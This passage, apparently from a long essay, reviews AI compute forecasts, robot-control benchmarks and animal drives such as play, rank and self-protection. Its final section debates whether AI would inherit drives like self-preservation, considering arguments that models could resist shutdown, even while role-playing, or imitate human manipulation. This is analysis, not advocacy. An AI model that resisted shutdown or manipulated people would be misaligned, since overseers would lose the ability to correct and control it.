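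Evolution's total therefore hugely overestimates the computation engineers need for at least some human abilities. Cotra used the anchor only as a rough upper bound, so this doesn't refute her, but it shows that engineers can avoid most of evolution's waste. For these abilities, they already need about ten orders of magnitude less computation than evolution used, a saving equal to the middle of the three figures Shulman and Bostrom suggested.

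The lifetime anchor seems to have been too low. Current models have probably passed it by a wide margin, but AI has not yet had the transformative effect Cotra was forecasting. Slow adoption could explain some of that delay, since businesses take time to reorganise around a new technology.

### Why the 2020 forecast was too late

Scott Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, looks for the mistake that put Cotra's median as late as 2050. It draws on a report card by John Crox, who compared actual trends with the assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson. Davidson's 2023 version of the model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research.

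Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. They did not include the growing length of training runs, but their largest error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built.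 She acknowledged that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while much more room for improvement remained at the frontier.

A small error in the growth rate of effective compute shifts the forecast more than a large error in an anchor. Suppose AI needed 10^12 times as much effective compute as the largest model of 2020. That would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, but only 12 years at 10.7-fold. A requirement a thousand times higher would add only about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one, which is why the choice of anchors mattered little. Alexander adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the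 forecast barely changes if we keep only the medium-horizon one. When Crox put the corrected growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander also agrees with Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important growth rates instead of ranges. Partly as a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now consider likely.

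The review may still understate the role of algorithms, because it says that progress since 2020 "really has come from compute". Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much training compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Three years of growth at the review's rate of 3.6-fold a year would have meant 47 times as much. This compares two companies, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. But according to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. A forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, offers a guess that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress.

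Yudkowsky predicted that more efficient methods would overtake estimates like Cotra's, and he was right that methods would become more efficient. Alexander doesn't think the improvement is the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind, since most of it came from steady gains within the same general approach. The clearest break in the trend came in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

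### What language models owe to human text

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their intelligence is more like a case of homology, with text taking the place of genes, than an independent origin like that of octopuses. Their progress therefore does not show that intelligence was easy to produce.

There is some evidence that AI models inherit our mistakes along with our knowledge. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) summarises a companion study in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors were highly correlated (r = 0.77), and they guessed too high or too low on much the same topics as people had before ChatGPT existed. Three independently evolved minds would probably have made more varied mistakes.

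We can roughly estimate how much computation the text represents. Suppose a model learns from ten trillion words, and each took its writer three seconds. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain, the writing took

10^13 words × 3 s × 10^15 FLOP/s = 3 × 10^28 FLOP

This is about 300 times the 10^26 FLOP used to train the model. It still leaves out everything the writers had to learn first, and the earlier generations who developed the languages and sciences they used. To include all of that, we can count the brains of everyone who has ever lived, which demographers estimate is about 110 billion people. At 10^24 FLOP each, their brains performed about 10^35 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the evolution anchor.

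If language models got only human culture from their training text, they still needed far less computation than evolution used. But people could write that text only because they had evolved brains capable of language and reasoning. If the text also passes on some of the ways of thinking that evolution produced, the models depend on evolution's computation as well as their own, and they are weak evidence of how much computation it would take to produce intelligence without evolution's contribution. Nobody knows how much of that contribution the text passes on.

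This weakens some conclusions much more than others. The success of language models is poor evidence that a search starting from nothing would find intelligence easily, and it is of little use for estimating how often intelligence evolves on other planets. It is also weak evidence about the step from a crow's intelligence to ours, because the models had help from humans, who had already taken that step.

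The dependence on text matters much less for AI timelines. Engineers can keep using the text, so a forecaster needs to know how hard AI is to build with it. The dependence would matter if it limited AI to what people already know, but no one had written down the formula that Claude calculated for von Hippel. Developers also train models in a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. It depends less on human examples, though the model has already learned from human text by then.

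A shortage of new data could still slow progress. People learn from far less text than AI models do, and one contributor to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting project, considers this difference one of the more plausible remaining obstacles to human-level AI.

### Moravec's prediction about old skills

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that the skills that have been evolving longest should be the hardest to engineer. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine these abilities. Abstract reasoning is much more recent and seems difficult partly because we are not very good at it. Moravec therefore expected computers to match adults at mathematics or board games long before they could see and move as well as a one-year-old.

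The order of events has largely matched his prediction. In late 2026 AI was solving major problems in mathematics, while robots still struggled with ordinary household tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of these 100 attempts.

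Tasks that need precise contact are harder still. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports a test in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot arm, with separate software turning its instructions into joint movements. The model put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. When it controlled a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, it lasted only five seconds because it could not respond fast enough.

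But the gap is closing quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index, which measures the best system's odds of beating an older robot-control model. Those odds rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. Two language models now rank above every system designed specifically to control robots. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks in tests with real robots remain unsolved.

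These results fit Moravec's prediction better than his explanation for it. General models trained largely on text and images improved at robot control within months. If old skills were hard because evolution spent so long refining them, engineers should have needed a long search for each one. A simpler explanation is that developers had trillions of words to train models on but very few recordings of robot movements. According to 机器之心, OpenAI had closed its earlier robotics team because robot data was so expensive. The software that controls the joints does part of the work of an animal's nervous system, so the language models have not yet learned the oldest skills by themselves.

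Every lineage that evolved to reason well could already see, move and find food, but AI models learned to do advanced physics before they could reliably handle a puzzle piece. They did not pass through anything like a crow's level of ability on the way, so the time evolution took to get from worms to crows may not correspond to any stage in AI development.

### Convergence among artificial networks

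Separate groups of engineers sometimes invent the same thing, which could be a further sign that there are only a few good ways to build a mind. Spiro identified 14 features of neural networks that were each invented three to five times by different research groups. One is attention, which lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most at a given moment. When Spiro counted only inventions from different fields with no authors in common, attention still had four origins.

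These are weaker cases of convergence than the separate origins of eyes. Octopuses could not copy their eyes from ours, but ideas can spread between research groups whose papers share no authors. The researchers may still have read the same papers, attended the same conferences and used the same kind of chip. Spiro estimates that there are only about 20 major research groups.

Spiro also tried to measure the advantage engineers have over blind mutation. He collected 935 published experiments in which researchers removed or changed one part of a network. Of the experiments that removed a whole component, 13% improved performance, compared with 1% to 6% of mutations in living things. Spiro attributes the difference to engineers choosing changes they expect to help. However, a language model extracted 795 of the 935 results from papers, and the 140 he collected by hand included no improvements.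 Researchers also often remove a component to show that it was useful rather than to improve the design. Even if the numbers are right, an advantage this small could explain very little of the ten orders of magnitude by which engineers have beaten evolution.

Networks may also converge on how they represent the world, and the most striking comparison is with brains. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers trained networks to recognise objects, then used the networks' internal activity to predict how neurons in a macaque's visual system would respond. The early stages of the networks best predicted responses in the early visual areas, and the later stages best predicted responses in the later areas.

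Dittrich and Kinne think that brains and neural networks face the same pressure. Both have to make predictions with limited resources in changing conditions, which favours representations that remain useful across those changes. For example, a system that recognises cows by the grass around them will fail to recognise one on a beach.

They acknowledge a strong alternative explanation, that the networks resemble brains because they learn from similar images, do a similar task and have a structure suited to vision. To test between the two explanations, they propose varying the range of conditions in which a network learns while keeping the data and the structure the same. If their theory is right, networks that learn in more natural conditions should resemble brains more closely, even when they are no more accurate. Until someone runs such a test, the resemblance is good evidence that certain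 visual problems have a natural solution, but not that intelligence in general does.

### What forecasters use instead of evolution

Forecasters can now study capable AI systems, so they no longer need to rely as much on brains or evolution. The most common method is to measure how AI performance has changed and project the trend forward.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, developed a popular measure of AI progress called the time horizon. Researchers record how long people take to do a set of tasks, most of them in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If a model can do half of the tasks that take people an hour, its time horizon is one hour.

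*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses this trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate all the coding at an AI company. It keeps Cotra's idea of effective compute but replaces her anchors with the observed relationship between compute and time horizons. The model accounts for the possibility that progress slows if chips, money or energy run short, or speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. It also allows time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because a system that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.

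In December 2025, the model's median date for an AI that could replace a company's best programmers was 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 in the project's earlier model. Most of the change came from a different estimate of how much AI would speed up its own development, so forecasts of this kind still depend heavily on judgement.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, focus on what would happen if compute grew more slowly. In their model, companies need compute both to discover better algorithms and to train models, so a slowdown would delay both. They assume that software improvements cannot keep accelerating without more compute, while *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats such acceleration as possible.

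Other forecasters combine many tests, as Ho and colleagues did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses this approach and finds that progress became almost twice as fast around April 2024. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have missed that change, much as Cotra's forecast missed the speed of algorithmic progress.

Trend forecasts have their own weaknesses. They assume that success on tests translates into useful work, and they depend on a judgment about how long a time horizon counts as human-level. The best models had also mostly outgrown METR's original set of tasks by late 2026, according to *My picture of the present in AI*. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

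## Which drives recur in intelligent animals

Trends in compute and test scores help forecasters predict what AI systems will be able to do, but not what those systems will try to do. To predict the latter, some people look for drives that recur in animals wherever intelligence evolved. It takes more evidence to establish a drive than an ability. A crow that picks the right tool a few times has shown that it can choose tools, but to show a drive, an animal has to act on it repeatedly, in different situations, when it could be doing something else.

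The table covers six drives in six groups of animals. Most entries for elephants and dolphins come from observation, while many of the others come from experiments. "Unknown" means there is no good evidence either way.

| Animals | Self-protection | Exploration | Play | Dominance | Care for others | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crows and parrots | Hesitate to feed beside new objects | Young ravens regularly handle objects | Both play with objects | Some crow families have a dominant breeding male | Pairs raise chicks; some carrion crows have helpers at the nest | Scrub jays move stored food that a rival saw them hide |
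| Octopuses | Block their dens with rocks | Explore a new tank intensively at first | Play with objects, but not with each other | Larger ones displace smaller ones in captivity; lasting ranks in the wild unknown | Mothers guard their eggs; care for others unknown | Camouflage; misleading a particular rival unknown |
| Bees | Bite and sting attackers | Make learning flights before foraging | Bumblebees roll balls | Bumblebee queens and workers fight over laying eggs | Workers feed the colony's larvae | Unknown |
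| Elephants | Bunch together when threatened | Unknown in comparable tests | Calves play together | Older females usually outrank younger ones | Females help to look after each other's calves | Unknown |
| Dolphins | Avoid waters with many sharks | Examine themselves in mirrors | Play with bubble rings | Male alliances compete over females | Killer whale mothers seem to teach their calves to hunt | Unknown |
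| Great apes | Chimpanzees give alarm calls at snakes | Captive apes examine new objects; wild ones are often wary | Play with objects and with each other | Strong in chimpanzees and bonobos, in different forms | Mothers care for their young for years | Low-ranking chimpanzees take food that a dominant one cannot see |

Natural selection gives every organism a drive to protect itself, whether or not it is intelligent. Exploration and play seem to accompany flexible learning, since they appear in the solitary octopus as well as in animals that live in groups. Dominance and care for others' young occur mostly in social animals.

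Care and deception don't fit this sorting perfectly. An octopus lives alone, yet she guards her eggs and her camouflage can fool predators. But only an animal that lives among others has a reason to raise another's young or to hide food from a rival that was watching.

### Self-protection and when it gives way

Bumblebees often lift one or more legs when a threatening object approaches, as Varnon, Vallely and colleagues (2021) describe in *The disturbance leg-lift response (DLR)*. A bee's caution can also outlast the threat. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* reports that bees respond more warily to ambiguous signals after a simulated predator attack, and more positively after an unexpected reward.

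Octopuses take precautions before any threat appears. In *"She's Bouncing the Ball!" On the Uncanny Way Octopuses Play*, Toomey describes how the psychologist Jennifer Mather watched a common octopus near Bermuda collect several rocks, slide into its den and pull the rocks in behind it before going to sleep. Toomey takes this as proof of foresight, but an inherited habit of closing the den would look no different. The same uncertainty applies to the octopuses that carry coconut shells.

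Since all these animals probably inherited the beginnings of self-protection, we can learn more from intelligent animals that stop protecting themselves.

Most female octopuses breed only once. After laying her eggs, a mother guards and cleans them, eats little or nothing, and dies around the time they hatch. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky reported removing the optic glands, small hormone-producing organs near the eyes, from females that had already laid eggs. The females stopped brooding, started eating again and lived much longer. A hormonal signal had therefore stopped them from eating; their bodies had not simply worn out.

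A honeybee worker can die even more abruptly. Her sting is barbed, so it lodges in the skin of a mammal and tears out of her body when she pulls away. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection could favour such sacrifices. A gene for helping relatives can spread if

r × b > c

where b is the number of extra offspring the relatives gain, c is the number the helper gives up, and r measures how closely they are related. Workers rarely lay eggs that survive, so c is close to zero, and a small improvement in the colony's chances can outweigh a worker's death, even after counting the work she would have gone on to do. An octopus mother helps her own offspring instead of her sisters', but the logic is similar. If she is unlikely to survive long enough to breed again, she loses little by spending everything on the eggs she has.

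In both animals, self-preservation is strong only as long as it helps pass on genes. The octopus is the more important case because it is one of the most intelligent invertebrates, and its intelligence does nothing to prevent its death. However, there is no sign that a brooding octopus understands that it is about to die, so the case doesn't show whether an animal would avoid death if it could foresee and prevent it. Humans do foresee death and usually avoid it when they can, though some give up their lives for their children or even for strangers.

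### Play in octopuses and bumblebees

Play is surprising in an octopus or a bee because it has no obvious use. Researchers mostly identify it by five criteria from the biologist Gordon Burghardt. The behaviour must serve no immediate purpose, be voluntary or rewarding in itself, differ in form from the useful behaviour it resembles, recur without becoming a fixed routine, and begin when the animal is relaxed.

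Mather and Roland Anderson, a biologist at the Seattle Aquarium, applied the idea to octopuses in an experiment published in 1999. As Toomey describes it, they gave eight young giant Pacific octopuses floating pill bottles that were black or white and smooth or rough. Each octopus had ten half-hour trials. All eight touched the bottles with their arms or suckers or held them to their mouths, which Mather and Anderson counted as investigation. Two also squirted water at a bottle, then squirted it again after it drifted away and the tank's current brought it back. After watching one do this 16 times, Anderson telephoned Mather to say that the octopus was bouncing a ball.

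Octopuses also squirt water at things they want to get rid of, such as scavenging fish, so an octopus that repeatedly squirted a bottle might have been trying and failing to drive it away. Mather thinks the animals were finding out what they could do with the bottle. Only two of the eight octopuses behaved this way, which is weak evidence, but later experiments found play that involved the arms, which is harder to explain as an attempt to remove something.

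Kuba, Byrne and colleagues (2006), in *When do octopuses play?*, gave 14 common octopuses two Lego objects and two kinds of food on seven consecutive days. Nine showed play-like behaviour with the Lego, mostly between the third and sixth days, after they had explored the objects and become used to them. Hungry and well-fed octopuses did not differ significantly, which makes it less likely that they were looking for food.

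Jarmoluk and Pelled (2025), in *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides*, filmed a third species. They tried to teach nine octopuses to unscrew the cap of a test tube to get a shrimp, and three learned. After eating the shrimp, all three played with the floating cap, releasing it into the current and catching it again more than five times in a row. None of the nine played with the tube, although it floated in a similar way. Only the three that learned to open the tube ever had a loose cap, so we can't tell whether the others would have played with one too. Jarmoluk and Pelled noticed that the octopuses that played also approached their keepers, while those that stayed in their dens did not play.

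The bumblebee experiments are larger and better controlled. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) connected a nest to a feeding area by a clear path. One side of the path had nine wooden balls that could roll, and the other had nine fixed to the floor. For three hours a day over 18 days, 45 bees could walk straight to unlimited food or leave the path to visit the balls. They rolled balls 910 times in total, between 1 and 117 times each. Before rolling their first ball, bees entered the two sides about equally often. Afterwards they preferred the side with movable balls, entering it 1,467 times and the other side 952 times.

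Galpayage Dona and colleagues considered several other explanations for the ball rolling. If the bees were looking for food, they should have probed the balls with their tongues, but none did, and most kept rolling balls on later days, when they already knew where the food was. If they were clearing clutter, they should have pushed the balls away from the path, but they rolled them in all directions. Male bees might have mistaken the balls for females, but they showed no mating movements during 330 rolls.

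A second experiment tested whether the bees lost interest as the balls became familiar. Bees that were at most three days old at the start rolled balls 11 times on average, compared with four times for bees more than ten days old, although the balls were equally new to both groups. Young mammals also tend to play more than adults.

In a third experiment, 42 bees passed through a blue chamber and a yellow chamber at different times, and only one of the two contained balls. When the bees later had to choose between the chambers, both now empty, they tended to choose the colour where they had found balls (p = 0.026), although they also generally preferred yellow. Rolling a ball therefore works as a reward, much as sugar does, but the experiment can't show whether the bees enjoy it.

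Kuba and colleagues think octopuses and vertebrates are highly unlikely to have inherited play from a common ancestor, because that ancestor may have been too simple to play. The same reasoning applies to bees. If these behaviours are all play, then play probably evolved at least three times, in vertebrates, molluscs and insects. Crows and apes may have inherited it from a common ancestor, though, since Jarmoluk and Pelled cite reports of play in fish and reptiles.

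Play most likely evolved separately in these animals because it lets them practice skills they have to learn. Bumblebees get nectar from flowers faster as they gain experience, and octopuses have to open many kinds of shell. *Development of cognition in corvids* describes a comparison of three species from the crow family and three parrot species, in which combining objects during play went together with solving problems, though this is only a correlation. Play clearly doesn't require a large brain, and it seems more closely linked to learning by handling things, which many animals do, than to exceptional intelligence.

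### Curiosity and fear of new things

An animal that learns has to decide when to look for new information and when to use what it already knows. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes how forager bees first explore in various directions from the hive, then switch to long, direct flights to find food. Rats venture out from a home base, and octopuses and cuttlefish explore intensively when someone puts them in a new tank. These animals have very different brains, so some form of exploration is probably useful to almost any animal that learns where things are.

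But unfamiliar things can be dangerous, and many clever birds avoid them. In *Socio-ecological correlates of neophobia in corvids*, Miller, Lambert and colleagues (2022) tested 241 birds from ten species of the crow family in ten laboratories. They measured how long each bird took to touch its usual food when the food was alone, next to a new object or next to an unfamiliar coloured jelly. They repeated the tests three times over six to eight weeks. To allow for birds that were just slow to eat, they subtracted each bird's time with the food alone from its time with the new item.

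Most species took longer when something new was present, especially an object. Ravens were more afraid of new objects than New Caledonian crows were, although both species have passed planning tests, so similar intelligence can come with quite different responses to novelty. Individual birds were fairly consistent, and differences between them accounted for about 46% of the variation in their responses. Only the New Caledonian crows showed no such consistency, but they were also the only birds that had been living in the wild, so some may have been getting used to captivity during the tests.

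Bird species that use cities, live in family groups or form large flocks were less afraid of new objects. Birds in groups share the risk of approaching something dangerous, and city birds meet new objects all the time. Species that store large amounts of one food in certain seasons were also less fearful. With unfamiliar food, only flock size mattered, and species with smaller flocks were less afraid. Most species were tested in only one laboratory each, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the species from that of the laboratory. The laboratory did affect the results for pinyon jays, one of three species tested in two laboratories.

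The same research network then expanded the comparison to 1,439 birds from 136 species. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025) found that birds with specialised diets and birds that migrate were the most fearful of new things. A bird that eats only a few things gains little from investigating new ones, and a migrant keeps passing through places whose dangers it doesn't know. In an earlier comparison of 61 parrot species, those that ate many insects were more fearful than those that ate leaves.

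Exploration therefore recurs, but how much an animal explores depends on its diet and the dangers it faces. The evidence doesn't show that more intelligent animals are always more curious.

### Rank in chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest living relatives and have similar mental abilities. Males are larger than females in both species. Adult male chimpanzees dominate all the females, but female bonobos often outrank the males.

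*Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined records from six wild communities, collected at various times over 30 years. In 1,786 conflicts between a male and a female, the male submitted 61% of the time, though this ranged from 18% to 100% across communities and years. In the five communities with more detailed records, the average female outranked about 70% of the males, and a female held the top position in slightly under half of the years studied.

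Surbeck and colleagues tested three hypotheses to explain this variation. The records supported the hypothesis that females gain power by forming coalitions. Females had more power where they formed coalitions more often, and 85% of their coalitions were against males. The evidence for this link was strong in one version of the analysis (p < 0.001) and borderline in another (p = 0.059), and the link might partly run the other way if powerful females find it easier to attract allies. The records did not support the other two hypotheses: that a high proportion of males leads to more fights among them, leaving some males so used to losing that they also give way to females, and that males have less control when several females are sexually receptive at the same time.

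Bonobos' reputation for peacefulness is less secure. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,243 aggressive acts in nine groups of zoo chimpanzees and 13 groups of zoo bonobos, and found no overall difference in aggression between the species, even when counting only acts with physical contact. Chimpanzee males were more aggressive than chimpanzee females, while bonobo males and females were about equally aggressive. Female bonobos attacked males more often than female chimpanzees did.

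Zoos remove many of the differences in food and habitat that complicate comparisons in the wild, but this may also hide how chimpanzees and bonobos behave when food is short. Wild chimpanzees sometimes kill members of their own group, and nobody has reported this in bonobos. Aggression also varied a lot between zoo groups of the same species.

The difference between bonobos and chimpanzees may have started with food. According to *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, bonobo habitats have larger and more stable food supplies, which allow females to stay together all year. Female chimpanzees spend more time apart when fruit is scarce, so they have fewer chances to form alliances.

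Both species compete for rank, so neither shows that intelligent social animals can do without dominance. But they show that intelligence doesn't determine who dominates whom or how violently. A species also doesn't have to be especially intelligent to care about rank, since chickens, spotted hyenas and rock hyraxes all have social ranks. The usual explanation is that high rank helps an animal reproduce. *Paternity and kin structure among neighbouring groups in wild bonobos at Wamba* notes that in many group-living species, higher-ranking males father more offspring. A solitary animal can still fight over food or a den, but it has no lasting position in a group to defend.

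### Alliances, care and deception

Dolphins compete with each other but also cooperate a lot. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007) describes how bottlenose dolphins form alliances that join into larger alliances, which is rare even among monkeys and apes. Dolphins can change sides depending on the situation, and some take on particular roles when a group cooperates. Killer whales, which are large dolphins, may teach their calves to catch seals on beaches. The elephants that waited for a partner before pulling a rope cooperated in a simpler way, for an immediate reward.

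Intelligence probably allows more complicated alliances, because these require an animal to remember who helped whom. But it doesn't seem to be why animals help each other at all. Honeybee workers have tiny brains, yet they feed larvae that are not their own. Most birds and mammals, clever or not, care for their young. Hamilton's rule explains much of this behavior, since the animals being helped are usually relatives.

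There is less evidence about deception than about any of the other drives. Scrub jays that have stolen food tend to move their own stores if another jay watched them hide the food, but jays without experience of stealing do not. The jays may be using their own behaviour to predict what a rival will do. Even so, their deception is a means of keeping their food. Nobody has shown that any animal wants to deceive others for the sake of it, so deception may not be a drive in the sense that self-protection or play is.

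### Does intelligence need a society?

If intelligence evolved only in social animals, we would expect it to come with social drives. Many biologists have thought that it evolved only in such animals. Under the social brain hypothesis, intelligence evolved through an arms race in social skill. Rival ecological hypotheses emphasise the difficulty of finding and extracting food.

The social hypothesis began with primates, in which species with larger groups tend to have larger brains. This relationship did not hold in other kinds of animal, according to a letter published by Inference. In birds, brain size correlated with pair-bonding and parenting instead, so researchers broadened the hypothesis to include other forms of social life. The broader version fits the evidence on birds but is harder to test. Even in primates, researchers disagree about whether diet or group size predicts brain size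 better.

Whales and dolphins fit both explanations, because their brain size is related to their social structure and to the variety of prey they eat. Marino and colleagues favour a largely social explanation for the similarities between dolphin and primate intelligence. They also point out that the first big increase in relative brain size among toothed whales, which include dolphins, came at about the time echolocation seems to have evolved. Those early brains may have grown at least partly to process a new sense.

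Octopuses are a much clearer test. They are mostly solitary and get no parental care after hatching. Most species live only a year or two, and even the giant Pacific octopus lives only four or five. *Evolution of cephalopod nervous systems* concludes that octopuses disprove the idea that large brains evolve only in long-lived animals with complex societies and parental care.

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond this single counterexample and compared species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. The researchers published their predictions before analysing the data, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterwards. The sample included 79 species, according to Nautilus' *How the Rule Breaking Octopus Is Rewriting the Evolution of Intelligence*. Species that live in shallow water or on the seafloor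 tended to have larger brains. These habitats are complicated and offer calorie-rich prey, so a clever animal can get the food that a large brain needs. LSE's *Ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence of a link between brain size and social living.

Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, as the comparison between ravens and chimpanzees showed. Basava and colleagues also warn, in a passage quoted by ScienceAlert, that correlations can't separate cause from consequence. A species might move into a complicated habitat because it already has a large brain, rather than evolve a large brain because of the habitat. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* adds that researchers making such comparisons have to infer past conditions from present ones, and the ancestors of today's octopuses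 may have lived differently.

Despite these problems, a single intelligent, solitary lineage is enough to refute the claim that intelligence always needs a society. Other animals' minds may still have mattered to the evolution of octopus intelligence, because octopuses have to outwit prey and predators. But an octopus mother dies before her young could learn anything from her, so each generation starts from scratch. Intelligence that depends on language and accumulated knowledge, as ours does, may well need a society even if an octopus's doesn't.

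The octopus shows that flexible intelligence doesn't automatically bring social drives. Octopuses play with objects but not with each other, according to a companion paper to *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*. Nobody has seen them form lasting alliances or raise each other's young. Ravens, dolphins and apes probably have social drives because they live in groups.

### Intelligence or natural selection?

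All the animals in the table are products of natural selection, and this limits what any comparison between them can show. Suppose we want to know how likely an intelligent agent would be to protect itself if natural selection had never shaped it, which we can write as

P(drive | intelligent, not selected)

Animals let us estimate only two other quantities:

P(drive | intelligent, selected)

P(drive | not intelligent, selected)

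Nearly all animals protect themselves, whether or not they are intelligent. Selection had already given them this drive before any of them became intelligent, so we would see the same pattern whether intelligence always produced self-protection or never did. Studying another hundred species wouldn't help us tell which is true, because selection would have shaped those as well.

Comparisons are more useful for exploration and play, because some animals explore and play more than others. Even if more intelligent animals explored more, there would be two possible explanations. Learning might lead directly to exploration, because any system that learns needs new information, or natural selection might have favoured an urge to explore in animals that could learn from what they found. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in bees, crows and octopuses, but only the first predicts curiosity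 in an intelligent agent that never evolved.

The evidence is stronger when a drive is missing. Octopuses are intelligent but don't live in ranked groups or look after each other's young, so intelligence doesn't guarantee either of those drives, even in an evolved animal. One good counterexample is enough to show this, but no number of intelligent animals with a drive can show that their intelligence produced it. The sacrifices of octopus mothers show that selection can switch off self-preservation in an intelligent animal, but not what such an animal would want if selection hadn't shaped its motives. Domesticated animals don't show this either, because domestication changes which traits selection favours without removing selection.

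## Arguments over whether evolved drives carry over to AI

Evidence from animals can't separate the effects of intelligence from those of natural selection, so people arguing about AI's motives have to start from a theory of where drives come from. Some trace drives to natural selection and conclude that AI need not have them. Others think certain drives follow from pursuing almost any goal, whatever the agent's history. A third group expects competition between companies to put AI systems through a selection process of their own.

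### Drives as a product of natural selection

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and held that the goal itself has to come from elsewhere. Natural selection gave animals their goals by building survival instincts into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, they argued, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

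Zador and LeCun use animal examples to argue that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and although males sometimes fight over females, females don't seek dominance.

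The elephants are a good example because males and females of the same species presumably have similar intelligence, so something else must explain why they differ in the drive. Chimpanzees and bonobos support the same conclusion. But all these animals protect themselves from danger, so the examples don't show whether an intelligent agent could lack self-preservation. For that, Zador and LeCun rely entirely on their claim about where the instinct came from.

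The philosopher Maarten Boudry restated the argument in 2026 in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress. He thinks the word "goal" misleads people. An animal's goals persist from one situation to the next and ultimately trace back to the spread of its genes. A chess program's goal is to win the current game. The program won't resist being switched off one move before checkmate, even though it can't win while unplugged. Boudry would give advanced AI similarly limited goals, which apply only while the system is running and which new instructions always override. Developers could also give zero reward for any resistance to shutdown.

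Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that there may be no lasting agent to protect. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that a single AI product may use dozens of specialised models, each for one brief task.

The best reply is that a chess program may be indifferent to shutdown because it has no representation of itself or its effects on the world. If so, it is poor evidence about an agent that can foresee a shutdown and prevent it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that chess programs lack this representation, and they expect companies to have strong incentives to build systems that have it, because those systems would be much more powerful. AI systems' goals may not stay short-lived either. A reader of Boudry's essay replied that the length of task AI agents can pursue has been doubling about every seven months.

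Language models could also pick up survival instincts from their training text, which was written by people who have them. Boudry accepts that models can imitate human lying and manipulation, and he considers this reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to a bank account. But he calls it role-play and denies that the model wants anything. That distinction matters for what we think a model is, but much less for predicting what it will do, since a model could resist shutdown while only playing a frightened person.

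### Drives as a means to other goals

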